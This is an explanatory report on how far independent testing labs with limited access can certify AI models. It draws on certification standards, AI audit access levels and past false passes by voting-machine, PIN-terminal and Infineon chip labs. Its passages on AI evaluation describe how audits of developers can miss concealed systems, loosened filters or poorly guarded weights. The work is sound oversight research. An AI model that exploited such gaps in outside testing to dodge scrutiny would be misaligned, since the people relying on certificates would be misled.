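# Can independent testing labs with limited access reliably certify AI systems?

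## What a certificate claims and what a tester must be able to see

Product certification is a formal statement, by an organisation independent of the maker, that a product meets written requirements. Buyers, insurers and governments rely on it when they cannot examine a product themselves. AI models are especially hard for customers to examine, because ordinary use does not reveal whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or whether the safeguards its developer describes exist. A small number of outside organisations, known as AI evaluators, test models or review their developers' safety claims, and others increasingly treat their findings as a kind of certificate. How far those findings deserve trust depends partly on issues specific to AI and partly on what testers know when they sign, which is a much older question in certification.

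### From standard to certificate

Certification starts with a standard, a document that lists requirements and often the methods for testing them. A testing lab, separate from the maker, tests the product. A certification body, or certifier, reviews the results and decides whether to issue a certificate. The lab and certifier may belong to the same organisation. An accreditation body examines labs and certifiers and formally recognises those it finds competent.

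A certification scheme is the set of rules for certifying a given kind of product, including which standards and tests apply and whether anyone checks the product again later. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the requirements for certifiers in *Conformity assessment* (2012), usually called ISO/IEC 17065. Under its definitions, a scheme's owner can be a government, a trade association or the certifier itself. Some schemes keep sampling products from the factory and the open market, while others test the product type only once.

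The governing standard for labs is ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), which covers competence, impartiality and consistent operation. *National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP) Procedures and General Requirements* (Leaman and Hackett, 2020) describes how one accreditor, a programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies it. A lab applies, pays its fees and submits its written procedures. An assessor reviews them and then visits on an agreed date, normally for one to five days. The assessor works through a checklist, examines records and equipment, interviews staff and watches demonstrations of tests. The lab has 30 days to respond to any failings the assessor finds. Most fields also require proficiency testing, in which several labs measure the same or similar items and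 the accreditor compares their results, sometimes against a value it already knows. NIST returns within the first year and every two years after that. It can also make unannounced visits, though it schedules most of its extra visits in advance.

A lab that earns accreditation receives a certificate and a list of the test methods that the accreditation covers. The lab is not accredited for any other method.

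Certifiers must meet different requirements, which IECEx's *Check List for Certification Bodies* (2014) reproduces clause by clause from ISO/IEC 17065. A certifier may not design, make or install the product, or offer consultancy to its clients. The person who decides on the certificate must not have taken part in the evaluation. Staff who once advised on a product must stay out of decisions about it for a set period, often two years. Each certifier also needs a mechanism for overseeing its impartiality, such as a committee in which no single interest predominates. The people who run it may go to the authorities if top management ignores them.

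These rules govern the certifier's conduct, not whether the standard covers the right properties of the product. ISO/IEC state that 17065 sets no requirements for schemes or for how they are developed. A certifier can therefore obey every clause while applying a standard that omits the dangerous property. It must also limit its evaluation and decision to matters within the scope of the certificate. That clause protects makers from improvised demands, but it also leaves the certifier little ground for refusing a product over a hazard the standard omits.

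NIST's *National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program* similarly describes accreditation as "solely a finding of laboratory competence", not a guarantee of the lab's performance or its data. Under NIST (2016) procedures, a test report bearing the accreditor's mark must warn clients not to use the report to claim product certification or government endorsement. Accreditation therefore supports the claim that a lab is competent, but not the separate claims that a product met the standard or that it is safe.

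### Measuring, checking and judging

Much confusion about testing comes from treating three jobs as one: measuring a property, checking conformity and judging overall risk. Measuring a property yields a number or an observation, such as how hot a kettle's handle gets or how often a model writes working attack code. Checking conformity compares such results with a limit set beforehand and yields a yes or a no. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes audits this way, as comparisons of a product's behaviour with clearly stated expectations, and notes that they do not always leave room to consider the product's wider effects. Judging overall risk is more open-ended, because the assessor has to weigh all the evidence, take account of what was never collected, and decide whether the remaining danger is acceptable.

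In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, draws a similar distinction between generating facts and analysing evidence. He counts the tests for dangerous abilities that the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit METR run as fact generation, and METR's review of a sabotage risk report by the AI developer Anthropic as evidence analysis. He thinks the two plausibly require very different skills, and he sees little benefit in having the people who try to break into a company's computers work for the organisation that assesses the company as a whole.

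*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which he criticises for merging the two, gives a reason for joining them under a lead auditor. The paper warns of abstraction errors, where an audit is right about the thing it examined but wrong about the company. The tested model may be well controlled while another version with fewer safeguards runs internally. A developer may relax a filter after the test. Or it may guard its public service well but its stored models badly, so that a thief could run a stolen copy with no safeguards. The proposed lead auditor can hand specialist work to subcontractors, which narrows the disagreement. On either view, a good result in a capability test is not an assessment of the company that built the model.

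### What a tester may see

Testers can have different degrees of access to an AI model. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, they can also inspect the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Grey-box access falls between the two and may include the scores the model assigns to possible next words. Testers may also want to train the model further or try a version without guardrails, since only that version shows what the model could do if its guardrails failed.

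Black-box testing is better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, and this asymmetry matters most for certificates. A working exploit shows that the model can produce one, but if the tester doesn't get one, the model may lack the ability or the tester may not have found the prompt that brings it out.

Other kinds of access concern the company more than the model. Training records, incident reports, decision logs and accounts of how the company used its computing power can reveal systems that nobody offered for testing. Interviews with staff help a tester compare written policy with daily practice. Ordinary certifiers have strong access rights, at least on paper. IECEx requires every certification agreement to oblige the client to arrange access to documents, records, equipment, sites, personnel and even subcontractors, as needed for the evaluation.

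Unannounced visits remove the chance to prepare a site for inspection. Time also limits testing, because a tester with three weeks can try fewer approaches than one with six months and has less time to follow up odd results.

The right to publish determines whether anyone else learns what the tester found. Under ISO/IEC 17065, everything the certifier obtains or creates during its work stays confidential unless the client publishes it, the two agree otherwise or the law requires disclosure. Raji and colleagues cite an audit of the hiring-software company HireVue by the consultancy ORCAA as evidence that a company can distort even a hired consultant's work when publication goes through it. Some secrecy is legitimate, however, because a full account of a model's weak points would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues would allow summaries or redacted versions for the public while company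 boards, and in some cases regulators, receive the full text. But as Buck points out, when a conclusion rests on facts missing from the report, readers have to trust the assessor's judgement as well as the assessor's honesty.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance based on these kinds of access. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months with black-box access to several versions of a system and limited internal information. The auditor can catch abilities that standard tests bring out and obvious gaps in the documentation, but takes the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect intentional concealment. The second level takes months and requires grey-box access, staff interviews and a re-run of some of the company's own tests. It can catch negligence and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud. The third, a multi-year engagement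 with white-box access and authority to examine anything, should expose most concealment. Only the highest level, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and regular unannounced inspections, is meant to withstand a company that is actively trying to deceive. Their rough cost estimates run from $300,000–600,000 for an audit at the lowest level to several million dollars a year at the top two, and in January 2026 they judged the highest infeasible. The levels are based on reasoning about what each kind of access should reveal, not on measured detection rates.

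### Who chooses the tester, and who pays

Under ISO/IEC 17065, the maker of the product being tested is the client. The client usually chooses the certifier, signs a contract with it and pays it. ISO/IEC give the payment of fees as an example of a condition for certification. Labs also pay fees for their own accreditation, and according to Leaman and Hackett, those fees cover the American accreditation programme's costs.

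Somebody has to pay for certification, and a fee does not prove that the certifier is biased. Brundage and colleagues point to Underwriters Laboratories, a long-established product tester, as a sign that companies will buy certification when customers avoid goods without it. Passing a bad product can damage a certifier's reputation if the fault is discovered and buyers trace it back to the certifier. But a certifier that fails a product may lose the client, which is a more immediate loss. The same paper cites the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI evaluators face the same risk because few companies build the most capable models.

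ISO/IEC 17065 does not forbid this conflict, but certifiers must identify financial pressures on their impartiality and show how they remove or reduce them. Under the standard's definition, a certifier with conflicts of interest is still impartial if it resolves them so that they do not harm its work.

A certifier that refuses a certificate must tell the client why, but under the confidentiality rule it tells nobody else by default. Unless the scheme or the law provides otherwise, the maker can then take the product to another certifier without the public learning of the first attempt.

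### How much a pass is worth

A certificate is reliable to the degree that products that pass are less likely to have a serious flaw than untested ones. If both are flawed equally often, the certificate carries no information, however competent the lab.

In a hypothetical batch of 100 products, 10 have a serious flaw. A lab catches 60% of the flawed products and wrongly fails 5% of the sound ones. On average, 4 flawed products and 85.5 sound ones pass, so the chance that a passed product is flawed is 4/89.5, or about 4.5%, less than half the 10% risk before testing. If the lab caught 90% of the flawed products, that chance would be 1/86.5, or about 1.2%.

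Suppose the maker tries three labs that each catch 60% of flawed products, and keeps any pass. Suppose also that the labs' errors are independent, so one lab's miss doesn't make another's more likely. A flawed product fails only if all three labs catch it, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The other 78% of flawed products pass, as do nearly all sound ones. About 8% of the products that pass are then flawed, close to the 10% that were flawed before testing.

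| Invented case | Flawed products that pass (of 10) | Sound products that pass (of 90) | Chance that a passed product is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| One lab, catches 60% | 4 | 85.5 | 4.5% |
| One lab, catches 90% | 1 | 85.5 | 1.2% |
| Three labs, each catches 60%, maker keeps any pass | 7.8 | 90.0 | 8.0% |
| One lab, catches 90% of the flaws it tests for, but half the flaws lie outside the standard | 5.5 | 85.5 | 6.0% |

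If the procedure catches a share *d* of flawed products and wrongly fails a share *f* of sound ones, a pass multiplies the odds of a flaw by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*). That factor is 0.40/0.95, or 0.42, for the single 60% lab and 0.78 for the maker with three tries. Poor access lowers *d*, and so does a standard that omits the relevant hazard. In the last row of the table, an excellent lab does worse than the mediocre one because half of the flaws are of a kind it never looks for.

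The shopping case assumes that the labs' results are independent, which favors the maker. If all three labs ran the same test and missed the same flaws, the figure would stay at 4.5%, because a second and third attempt would change nothing. Real labs presumably fall somewhere between these two extremes, though a maker who already knows which lab is lenient does not need three tries.

In practice, *d* is hard to learn. A false pass, meaning a certificate for a product with a serious flaw, looks like any other pass in the lab's records. People discover it only when the product fails in use or somebody else tests it again.

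The question has become practical for AI because laws and a White House accord, all from 2026, give outside reviewers a formal role, yet reviewers have had little access to the systems they assess. Brundage and colleagues, describing the field as of December 2025, found that most evaluators had only black-box access, usually under individually negotiated, confidential contracts. Assessments covered a system at one point in time, though companies often updated their systems without letting outsiders reassess them. Evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Some developers have since promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which could raise *d* considerably if the promised access is real. Other industries have relied on paid testers with restricted access for decades, and investigators have documented some of their false passes in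 detail.

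## US voting machines: approved by accredited labs, then broken by independent researchers

Voting machines provide an unusually direct test of whether a paid lab's approval is reliable. From the mid-1990s until 2006, private labs hired by manufacturers tested most of the electronic voting systems used in the United States and recommended them for approval. Independent teams later examined the same products, in some cases the same software version, and found serious security flaws.

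### How the labs worked

The federal government issued voluntary standards for voting systems in 1990 and revised them in 2002, and most states made them binding by law. It did not supervise the labs that tested systems against the standards. The National Association of State Election Directors (NASED) volunteered to do so in 1992, and the labs it accredited were known as "independent testing authorities". Its auditors, also volunteers, visited the labs and reviewed their test methods and quality controls. NASED accredited Wyle Laboratories for hardware in 1994 and, in 1996, a software lab that the technology company Ciber later acquired. It accredited SysTest Labs in 2001, and SysTest eventually tested both hardware and software.

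*Independent Testing of Voting Systems*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the process from the labs' side. A manufacturer signed separate contracts with a hardware lab and a software lab, and each lab set its own price. Testing one system cost $150,000 to $400,000 and took between two months and a year. Once a manufacturer had submitted anything to a lab, it had to finish the process there. This made it harder for manufacturers to switch to a more lenient lab partway through, but it didn't stop them from choosing one at the start.

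The hardware lab tested polling-place equipment, partly by exposing it to heat, humidity, vibration and electrical disturbance. The software lab tested the programs that election offices use to prepare ballots and add up votes, and then the system as a whole. Both labs read source code. Much of that review concerned the code's tidiness, including naming, comments, module size and the complexity of the logic. It also covered some security problems, including passwords written into the code. The labs watched the manufacturer build the working program from the code they had reviewed. In AI testing, this would be called white-box access.

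David Wagner, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Congress that the standards exempted ready-made commercial software from part of the testing (*Testimony of Dr. David Wagner before House Committee*, 2006). He also objected to the secrecy of the results. The labs sent their reports to the manufacturer and to a NASED committee, and treated them as the manufacturer's property. If a system failed, only its manufacturer found out. When one state's chief election official asked a lab whether it had approved a particular system, the lab refused to answer.

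### Flaws in approved machines

The best-known early challenge came from four academics who obtained the source code of a widely used Diebold touchscreen machine. In *Analysis of an electronic voting system*, first released as a technical report in July 2003, Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues (2004) judged the machine's security to be far below the minimum expected in other fields. They found that users could gain powers they were not supposed to have, that the software used cryptography incorrectly and that the machine could be attacked over a network.

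In 2005 the Finnish researcher Harri Hursti demonstrated a different weakness in Diebold optical scanners in Florida. Removable memory cards carried ballot definitions to the scanner and vote totals back to the election office, along with small programs that the scanner ran when it printed reports. A card could therefore change the scanner's behavior as well as its data. Scoop's *What's All the Fuss About Diebold in FL & CA?* calls this kind of code an inherently insecure feature of both the scanners and the touchscreens.

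California asked three computer scientists, Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop, to investigate. In *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter* (2006), they wrote that one reason for the study was that the labs had not thoroughly tested or reviewed these small programs when they examined the rest of the code. The three looked only at the programming language, the software that ran it and other code connected with the memory cards, but still found several vulnerabilities, which they called serious but easy to fix. They thought that careful handling of the equipment could reduce the risk in the meantime. They reported on 14 February 2006, and California certified the system three days later, with conditions.

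Diebold hired Ciber to review the same code. CIBER (2006) marked the review as the property of the two companies and barred other uses without written approval. InternetNews's *Feds Failed to Warn on Flawed E-Vote Lab* reported that officials in California and other states relied on a Ciber report that dismissed concerns from experts who had demonstrated security flaws.

By July 2006, at least eight security studies in five years had each found previously unknown flaws in commercial voting systems that the labs had approved, according to Wagner. Independent experts had found one flaw three times, in 1997, 2003 and 2006, and the labs had never flagged it. Approved machines had also failed in use. In Carteret County, North Carolina, they permanently lost 4,400 votes in 2004. In Tarrant County, Texas, an approved system counted 100,000 votes that nobody had cast.

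Michael Shamos, who examined voting machines for Pennsylvania, told the *New York Times* that about half had significant defects the labs should have caught. This is the closest available figure to a failure rate, but it is one examiner's estimate and doesn't include the flaws the labs did catch. Testing presumably removed some defects, since manufacturers often corrected problems and resubmitted a system during the process, but the reports that would show the number were confidential.

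### California and Ohio test the machines again

In 2007 California's Secretary of State commissioned the University of California to run a "Top-to-Bottom Review" of voting systems made by Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. For each system, separate teams reviewed the source code, tried to break in, read the documentation and checked accessibility for disabled voters.

The independent teams also had limited access. Hoke and Kettyle (2007) spent seven weeks, from 31 May to 20 July, reviewing Diebold's documents for *Documentation Assessment of the Diebold Voting System*. They did not receive the technical files Diebold had prepared for the labs until 13 July, the day their analysis was supposed to end, and the set was never complete. They also could not interview local election officials about their experience with the machines or see the machines in a real election.

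A group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tried to break into the Sequoia voting system for California and then an ES&S system for Ohio, whose study, EVEREST, appeared in December 2007. Their assignment was to find and carry out attacks that could change votes, expose them or stop people voting. *Are Your Votes Really Counted?* (Balzarotti, Banks and colleagues, 2008) describes their method. They first collected the machines, source code, manuals, earlier test results and training from the manufacturer. Next they traced how data moved between components and how each component checked what it received. They then worked out who handled the equipment at each stage of an election, and started looking for weaknesses only after these steps.

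| | Manufacturer-paid labs | California and Ohio reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned the work | The manufacturer | The state |
| Access | Source code, documents and machines | Source code and machines; Diebold's documents came late and incomplete |
| Time | Two months to a year | Seven weeks for the Diebold document team |
| Main task | Check the system against the federal standards | Look for flaws, including by attacking the system |
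| Who could read the findings | The manufacturer and a NASED committee | The public |

Balzarotti and colleagues report major flaws in all the systems they analysed. California decertified its systems, and the Ohio study recommended that Ohio do the same.

The Diebold document review also covers the labs' original reports. Wyle described its methods and results in detail, and Hoke and Kettyle judged its reports reasonably thorough. But its source-code review relied heavily on automated tools and seemed to emphasise form. Wyle also listed requirements it had not tested, including protection of vote data against improper entry or retrieval during an election. Ciber's report on the central vote-counting software was 16 pages long and consisted mostly of generalities drawn from the standards. It did not make clear which tests Ciber had run, if any.

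Finding some of the problems required no hacking expertise. In its technical submission, Diebold described its protection against tampering by copying, without attribution, a chapter of a 1995 Microsoft guide to Windows NT, but the server it supplied to California ran Windows 2000. The server also held a program for displaying election results that was not on the list of certified software. Ciber had not remarked on the program's files, although they appeared in a directory listing attached to an earlier Ciber report. The security rules Diebold filed with Ciber were much stricter than those in its customer manuals, so counties may have run the system under weaker protections than Ciber had been told to assume. The optical scanners could also send results by telephone, apparently without encryption or any check on who was sending them.

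### The Ciber affair

A federal agency had found fault with Ciber a year earlier. Congress created the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) in 2002 and made it responsible for accrediting labs. By July 2006 the commission was ready to take over from NASED, but NIST would not have a list of recommended labs until after the November election. So the commission offered interim accreditation to the three existing labs and sent a consultant, Steven Freeman, to inspect them.

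*Election Assistance Commission (EAC) Interim Accreditation Independent Test Authorities (ITA) Assessment Report* (Freeman, 2006) covered two labs, Ciber and Wyle, which by then worked as partners. Ciber's testing practice, a small branch office, had written new quality procedures the year before but had not put critical ones into effect. It had no standard test methods. It either used tests developed by the manufacturer or wrote new ones for each product, so its results depended on the manufacturer's reading of the requirements. Freeman compared the two labs' reports and found that sometimes neither had run a required test because each expected the other to do it. Their shared checklist left out significant requirements, and Ciber's director said he did not have that version of it.

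Freeman proposed that Ciber continue with support from Wyle or from Ciber's parent company, subject to review after 120 days. According to Wilkey (2007), *Approval to Terminate the Review of CIBER's application*, Wyle and SysTest received interim accreditation in August 2006, but Ciber did not. In September the commission told Ciber to develop its own standard tests and to stop relying on manufacturers' test plans. Freeman returned in December and found significant improvements, but some failings remained.

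The public knew none of this when it voted in November. *U.S. Bars Lab From Testing Electronic Voting* (Drew, 2007) broke the story in the *New York Times* on 4 January, more than five months after the inspection. Drew reported that Ciber had tested most of the country's electronic voting systems. Ciber replied that its testing had not been flawed and that it had only failed to document all of it to the commission's satisfaction. The commission said it had not investigated whether Ciber's weaknesses had contributed to problems with particular machines.

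New York had a $3 million contract with Ciber to test its new machines, and the commission had not told the state that it had withheld Ciber's accreditation. Confessore (2007), in *New York State May Suspend Tests of New Voting Machines*, reported the state's reaction the next day, and IT World Canada later reported that New York had told Ciber to stop work. Testifying to Congress for the Brennan Center for Justice, Norden (2007) said in *Statement of Lawrence D. Norden* that the commission published Freeman's report only after weeks of public pressure. But the commissioners defended their oversight as transparent and rigorous, according to GigaLaw's *Election Officials Defend Tests on E-Voting Machines* (2007).

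In May 2007, while Freeman was still reviewing Ciber's latest answers, Wyle announced that it had hired two former Ciber employees, including the director of the testing practice that Freeman had criticised. The commission asked Ciber for an explanation and ended the review in June, and the application lapsed.

Ciber then applied under the permanent federal scheme. *NVLAP On-Site Assessment Report* (Hoolihan and Freeman, 2007) records a four-day inspection in December 2007, with Freeman as technical assessor. NIST recommended Ciber in June 2008. In *EAC Staff Recommendation on Laboratory Accreditation*, Hancock (2008) advised the commission to approve Ciber but to watch its first test closely, citing recent trouble with inexperienced labs. The commission approved Ciber on 7 October 2008 (EAC, *Commission Accredits Fifth Voting System Test Lab*, 2008).

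### Why the labs missed so much

The labs said in their defence that they tested what the federal standards (VSS) required. *Independent Testing of Voting Systems* states that "an ugly voting system that meets VSS requirements merits recommendation". Wagner partly agreed, saying that the standards demanded only superficial security testing and that the labs applied only the tests the standards prescribed. Norden cites a 2006 demonstration in which Princeton researchers loaded malicious software onto a certified Diebold machine through its memory-card slot. The guidelines did not specifically prohibit a machine from accepting code that way.

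But the standards did include relevant security requirements. One clause required controls to prevent "modification of compiled or interpreted code", and Wagner counted three major vulnerabilities in the previous two years that violated it. Another required protection against the many threats a system might face. The standards gave no test procedure for these requirements, and in practice the labs ignored them. The defence therefore holds better for the list of tests than for the standard itself. A more ambitious lab could have devised its own tests for these clauses.

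Labs also can't blame the standard for required tests that nobody ran. Freeman's cross-check is good evidence that required tests were skipped, although he does not say how often. The skipped tests probably explain some of the ordinary failures better than they explain the security flaws. Wyle was competent at the work it knew, but Freeman thought it would need more aggressive security testing before it could take charge of whole systems.

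Attacking a system takes different skills from checking that it works. Wagner told Congress that functional testing looks for behaviour that should be present, while security testing looks for behaviour that should be absent and has to assume an intelligent opponent. Balzarotti and colleagues add that ordinary software testers rarely consider hostile conditions. The university teams were trained in security testing and had been asked to do it, which probably explains much of the difference between their findings and the labs'.

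Limited access does little to explain the labs' failures, since they had the source code and the machines, often for longer than the academics did. California's certification testers had a narrower task than the labs and less access to some of the manufacturers' information, yet Hoke and Kettyle thought the state's testing was arguably more thorough. In one case, large-scale trials under simulated election conditions showed that about 20% of the machines in a lab-approved system would have failed at least once on election day.

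Wagner and Norden both objected to manufacturers paying the labs. Norden quoted a submission in which Wyle compared its relationship with clients to that of a lawyer or doctor. Being paid by manufacturers gave labs an incentive to be lenient, but the record doesn't show how much this affected their work. Diebold paid both Wyle and Ciber to test parts of the same system and received reports of very different quality. When New York State was the client, a consultancy it had hired found that Ciber's test plan gave no methods for testing most of the security requirements. Ciber said the plan was a draft. Labs also earned more when they found problems, because retesting raised the bill, so any pressure to be lenient would have come mainly from the hope of winning the next contract.

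Secrecy probably prolonged the failures more than it caused them. Hoke and Kettyle could see how little Ciber's report documented just by reading it, and Freeman compared two sets of reports and found that tests were missing. Until then, almost nobody outside the labs, the manufacturers and a volunteer committee had been able to read such reports. Officials also took a risk if they invited outside experts to examine the machines. After one Florida county official published the flaws that such experts had found, all three manufacturers certified in the state declined to do business with his county until the state intervened.

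### The federal programme since 2007

Under the permanent scheme, NIST's accreditation programme (NVLAP) assesses each lab, and the commission decides whether to accredit it. The commission also certifies the machines. At the start, it had three staff members and eight part-time technicians to review the labs' work. Its rules require it to publish test plans and test reports, but in 2007 Norden complained that the rules did not cover the manufacturers' technical files. He also wanted independent experts to make open-ended attempts to break into systems before certification.

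The closer supervision soon revealed problems at SysTest, a lab that had passed the interim inspection. Freeman (2007), in *EAC Interim Accreditation Program*, had explained that he worked alone, could not cover every item on his checklist and relied largely on records, interviews and some demonstrations. In October 2008, eight federal observers visited SysTest, which had eight days' notice, and watched it work for up to three days.

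NIST's *Reinstatement of Accreditation of SysTest Labs, Incorporated* (2009) includes the letter that followed. The testers appeared to be running their tests for the first time. Three test methods failed because of faulty procedures, mistakes or unfamiliar equipment, and the visitors pointed out anomalies the testers had not reported. An employee had also given a manufacturer the impression that its equipment would pass. SysTest called this an isolated and unintended incident, and NVLAP did not allege a direct breach of ethics. NVLAP suspended the lab that month and reinstated it four months later, after new training and another visit. The suspension did not affect machines already in place for the 2008 election.

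After the reforms, manufacturers still paid the labs directly. A 2007 bill in Congress, which did not become law, would have had them pay into an account held by the commission, and the commission would have picked labs at random. State participation in the federal programme also remained voluntary.

The programme still operates. NVLAP's *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2025) lists SLI Compliance, a Colorado lab, as accredited from November 2025 to the end of 2026. SLI Compliance has the same NVLAP lab code that SysTest had when it was suspended. Its accreditation covers the current federal guidelines, adopted in 2021, and the 2002 standards that Ciber and Wyle applied to Diebold's systems.

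## Payment terminals and secure chips: flaws missed by labs with deep access

The labs that approved American voting machines could read the source code but had little practice attacking systems. Labs that evaluate payment terminals and security chips specialise in such attacks, and they also see source code for the most demanding certificates. Independent researchers have still found serious flaws in products these labs passed, usually with much less access than a lab can demand.

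### How Common Criteria works

The main scheme in this field is Common Criteria, an international set of rules for evaluating the security of computer products. Government-appointed bodies run it, and in the 2008 cases below that body was GCHQ, the British intelligence agency.

The vendor first writes a security target, a document listing the parts of the product to be evaluated, the threats they should resist and the protections they contain. A vendor can base it on a protection profile, a ready-made list of requirements for one type of product, but vendors can also write these profiles. *Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) cites a 1999 profile for cash machines written by six companies, including Diebold. It stated that it had "elected not to include any security policy" and missed many problems that were already well known.

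Next, the vendor chooses and pays a lab licensed by a national body. The lab studies the design, tests the product, tries to attack it and reports to the national certification body. That body is supposed to check that the security target is appropriate and that the lab did its work properly. It then issues the certificate, which other member countries recognise.

Each certificate carries an evaluation assurance level (EAL) from 1 to 7, which measures how thoroughly the lab examined the product, not how much protection the product offers. At higher levels, the vendor must supply more detailed evidence about the design and code, and the lab must search harder for weaknesses. A plus sign means the evaluation exceeded the standard requirements for its level in some respect. A separate scale from 1 to 5 rates the vulnerability analysis by how capable an attacker the product must withstand.

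FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware and software, uses a similar arrangement. Vendors choose and pay commercial labs, and a government body issues the certificate.

### PIN terminals, 2008

Drimer and his colleagues at the University of Cambridge examined two of the most widely used PIN terminals in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Visa had approved both. The researchers bought two of each online, for less than $20 apiece.

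During a payment, the card and the terminal exchange the card's details and the customer's PIN. British banks had chosen cards that did not encrypt this exchange, so the terminal had to keep intruders away from the connection, but neither terminal model did. Their designers had protected the banks' secret keys fairly well but left the customers' data exposed.

To qualify under Visa's rules, a terminal had to meet at least one of four conditions: defeating its tamper detection cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or planting a device to steal PINs cost more than that, took more than ten hours, or was detectable. Drimer and colleagues found that neither terminal met any of these conditions. They repeated their demonstration for the BBC on a working terminal in a London shop, with the owner's consent.

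The Ingenico terminal was also labelled "Common Criteria evaluated". APACS, the British banks' trade association, had approved it based on a secret report by a licensed lab. GCHQ told the researchers that "evaluated" did not mean "certified", and that it would object only to a false claim of certification. As far as the researchers could tell, no national body had checked the lab's work. The terminal is therefore evidence against the Visa and APACS schemes, and against GCHQ's protection of the Common Criteria name, but not against the full Common Criteria process.

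APACS would not name the lab or the country that had licensed it, which made it hard to discipline the lab. APACS denied that the evaluations were defective and kept the terminals in service, arguing that tampering was harder than the researchers described and that criminals had simpler methods. It also called the number of compromised terminals minimal, although the researchers knew of two criminal cases in which prosecutors alleged thefts of eight-figure sums. Visa did not answer the researchers' questions, according to their web page, *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*.

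The report is secret, so outsiders don't know what the lab could see. But the researchers found the flaw with a few cheap terminals, so a lack of access can hardly explain why the lab missed it. The lab may instead have faced an impossible requirement. Drimer and colleagues doubted that any small, inexpensive terminal could protect the connection, and thought the protection profile should never have assumed that one could. In that case, an honest lab would have had to fail every such terminal, and the banks would have had none to buy.

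### Weak keys in Infineon chips, 2017

Infineon is one of the three largest makers of secure chips, which store secret keys inside identity cards, passports, computers and login tokens. In 2017, Nemec, Sys and colleagues reported in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* that a software library on Infineon's chips generated weak keys for RSA, a common method of encryption and digital signature. The flaw became known as ROCA.

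An RSA key depends on two large, secret prime numbers. Their product is public, and the key is safe only if nobody can work out the primes from it. Infineon's library built its primes from a fixed formula, probably to save time, which left a much smaller pool of candidates than it should have. For 512-bit keys, the pool shrank from about 2²⁵⁶ candidates to 2⁹⁹. For the 2048-bit keys in common use, recovering the private key from the public one would take a single processor core at most 100 years, and many processors could share the work.

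The library was in devices certified under FIPS 140-2 and under Common Criteria at EAL 5+. The faulty code dated from 2012 at the latest, and Nemec and colleagues estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. They included Estonia's national identity cards. An Ars Technica report, linked in the security company RSA's blog post *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), put the number of affected cards at 750,000. The Estonian authorities blocked these cards on 3 November 2017 and began issuing new digital certificates, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017). Officials said they had no evidence of identity theft.

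The researchers who found the flaw had no access to the library's code in any form. They collected a large number of keys that the chips had generated and worked out the formula from statistical patterns in them. They were following up an earlier study, in which the keys had looked less random than they should.

It is less clear what the labs could see. Nemec and colleagues write that the library came only as compiled files, without source code, even for certification. They may mean the lab that evaluated the chip, or only card makers certifying their own products built on it. If the chip's lab never saw the source code, limited access partly explains why it missed ROCA. But a lab could have found the statistical patterns without the code if it had thought to generate and study enough keys.

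### A timing leak in Infineon chips, 2024

A later flaw in Infineon's chips is a better test, because there is clearer evidence that the labs could read the code. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that the time taken by one step in creating a digital signature depended on a secret number. Someone with the chip and the right measuring equipment could use this variation, a kind of leak called a side channel, to recover the signing key.

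Roche, of the French security company NinjaLab, estimated that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years and gone undetected through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. The breakdown by chip family in his 2025 slides adds up to 77 certification reports. The evaluations were at or near the top of the scale for vulnerability analysis. They also covered the faulty part of the library, so the vendor can't blame a narrow security target.

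However, the 77 reports represent fewer than 77 independent searches, because many renewed an earlier certificate for the same chip. Nearly all came from one national body, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). If the labs used similar methods, they could all have missed the same flaws, so each new pass added little evidence that the chips were secure.

The range of affected products is also partly an estimate. Roche carried out the full attack on two products and found strong signs of the same weakness in two more. He suspected that every chip using Infineon's own library was vulnerable, but Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this.

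According to Roche, labs have the source code during a Common Criteria evaluation. Without it, he reconstructed the relevant part of the library by measuring electromagnetic signals from the chips, starting with a programmable smart card that contained a similar chip. EUCLEAK therefore shows most clearly of these cases that deep access does not by itself prevent false passes.

Roche did have plenty of time. He worked on the problem intermittently from early 2022 until the spring of 2024, and gave it up at one point. But he knew of no earlier side-channel attack on this version of the algorithm, and he quotes a 2020 paper that describes it as safe for that reason. A competent lab that tested only for known attacks could therefore have passed the chip in good faith. Infineon had even included a defence against such leaks, but it was too weak.

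The source code became more important once Infineon had a fix. The company offered Roche a patched chip to examine, but he declined because the repair would be hard to confirm without the code, and he left that job to the labs. A tester who knows which flaw to look for can check the code for it. Finding a new kind of flaw also requires somebody to suspect the part of the code that contains it.

The attack requires physical possession of the device, expensive equipment and considerable skill. NinjaLab advised owners of YubiKeys, popular login tokens that contain the chip, to keep using them because they still protected against fake login pages, a much more common threat. Owners can't update the software on tokens sold before the fix, so those remain vulnerable. The BSI later issued three new certificates for patched Infineon security chips used in computers, and was still reviewing other products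 when heise online published *EUCLEAK*.

### Why certified products fail

*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) blames the design of the schemes for many such failures. It compares modern certification with a 1970 report for the US Department of Defense, which recommended that a system be tested by experts acting for the authority responsible for it. The National Security Agency later evaluated products itself, but Common Criteria and FIPS 140 gave that work to commercial labs.

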